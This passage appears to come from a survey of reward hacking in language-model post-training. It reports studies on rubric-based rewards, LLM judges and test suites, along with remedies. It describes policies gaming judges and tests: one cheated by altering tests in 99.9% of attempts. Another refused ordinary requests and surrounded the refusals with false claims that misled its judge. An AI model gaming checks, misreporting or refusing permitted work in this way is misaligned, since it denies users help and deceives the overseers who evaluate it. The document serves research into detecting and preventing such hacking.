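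A weighted sum creates another kind of tie, in which an easy criterion can earn as much as a difficult one. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care, though the reminder is far easier to learn. After training on such sums, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria for making the right decision for the patient.

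Shortening the answers by 42% did not repair the damage. A stronger KL penalty repaired it, but only once the penalty had stopped the policy from learning. Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it recovered a third of the loss. The full method also voids a group's credit when the answer makes a specified serious mistake. It raised the score for appropriate decisions to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

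### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found an even simpler failure, in which a judge credits an answer for something it doesn't contain. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

A test of how common this is used 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the criterion and left the general statements in place. In a control version, it removed the general statements instead. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

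| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the score by only 11 points more than removing statements that didn't matter. So answers with and without the content usually tied on the criterion that required it.

A single undeserved high score can reverse the update for a response. Suppose four responses should score 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, but the judge wrongly gives the second 0.6. The group's mean rises from 0.45 to 0.5, and the second response's advantage changes from negative to positive.

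In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores sets the credit. The method also revises the rubrics during training and adds a reward for answers from which a small model can recover the relevant facts. On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points across three models and the best alternative algorithm by 0.2 to 1.8 points, though each result comes from one run. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores on two other medical tests by 1.2 and 2.6 points, which is a better estimate of what those checks contribute than the full method's lead over GRPO.

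### Policies that also fooled the stronger judge

The experiments above rely on a stronger judge to reveal the hack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, produced policies that fooled the stronger judge too. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used the small judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

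Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned a 9 from those judges, but the stronger judge's score rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking.

With judges that reasoned, both scores rose. The stronger judge's score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then steeply. In the examples the team checked, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded each refusal with false claims that misled the judge. Even after several rewrites of its instructions to address this pattern, the stronger judge failed to detect it.

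The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same policy scored 89.6%, higher than the 85.2% scored by Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of these differences. A non-reasoning judge with access to rubrics agreed with the stronger judge slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3 on an index where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies trained with it still fooled only that judge.

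Removing the ceiling did not stop policies trained with a reasoning judge from learning to mislead either. In another run, the reward was a response's win rate within its group, which cannot saturate, and the resulting misleading policy scored 90.8% on the creative writing test.

### Programs that pass the tests

Test suites, like judges, can pass programs that don't do the task. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

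A gap in the tests doesn't always lead to hacking. In an experiment by Zhang that the survey covers, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy benefited from the gaps without learning to exploit them more often.

The outcome is much worse when the policy can alter the tests. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in such a setting, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Cheating developed most readily when the policy rarely earned a reward by solving problems. This agrees with the calculation for tied responses, in which a more common exploit displaces a rare solution.

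Training on examples of cheating can also make a model more likely to cheat when reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

### When every response in the group is an exploit

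Once nearly every response earns 1, most groups provide no learning signal, so an exploit stops becoming more common. The lack of signal also prevents training from correcting the exploit. If a group contains seven exploits and one real solution, all eight earn 1, so the real solution gets no advantage even though it is the example the policy needs to learn from.

The groups that still produce a gradient make the problem worse. If seven exploits in a group earn 1 and one honest attempt fails and earns 0, GRPO reinforces the exploits and discourages the honest attempt. Dynamic sampling would fill the whole batch with such groups.

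Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that became stuck on responses that earned full marks without doing the task. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on maths problems with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. In five of ten runs the policy collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted, and the collapse was locked in within about 170 steps.

Repairing the scorer helps only if the policy still produces some real solutions. In the three-response example, the policy still solves the task about 4% of the time when its mean reward is 0.99. If the repaired scorer gives the exploit 0, about 30% of groups of eight contain a solution and can train the policy. If only one response in 1,000 were a solution, fewer than 1% of groups would contain one. The rest would again provide no training signal, because every response in them would earn 0.

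In the example, a KL penalty would pull the policy back to the original odds of two exploits for every solution, but it would not favour the solution.

### What the remedies leave open

Using a stronger judge reduces false credits and was the most effective single change in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it doesn't correct a rubric that omits something important. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this by repairing rubrics before training begins, while RACE rewrites them as scores saturate.

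Training a judge on known exploits also gives only partial protection. Li, Wu and Liu prevented the collapses this way, according to Gupta and Joshi. A later search then found new exploits that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Varying the criteria makes any one shortcut less reliable. Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

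| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropout also can't distinguish between two responses that meet every criterion, since both meet every subset.

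The same experiments tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, averaging 27.0 on medicine, probably because it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game. Moving weight away from saturated criteria helped in other studies, so whether it helps probably depends on how hard the remaining criteria are to game.

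Scoring the policy with a judge that isn't used in training can reveal a hack, but it gives the policy no training signal for correcting it. Using a trusted scorer for some of the training steps provides that signal. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the trusted scorer every ten steps was enough when the checker's flaw had only held accuracy back. Preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps, and the policy still kept producing the feature that the faulty checker wrongly rewarded.

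Stopping training at the right time preserves the best version of the policy. In the table above, the peaks with and without dropout are close, so a developer who stopped the medical run at its peak would have lost almost nothing by using the full rubric. But the peak is hard to find. Under the weak judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint in every run, long after the panel's score had peaked. A developer who waited for the training reward to level off would have stopped too late.

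The paper proposes a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers while given the rubric, and the signal measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. The signal followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's.

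All these stopping rules need a measure that falls or levels off when quality does. In the runs with reasoning judges, scores from both the training judge and the stronger judge kept rising, and the team discovered the hack by reading the answers.
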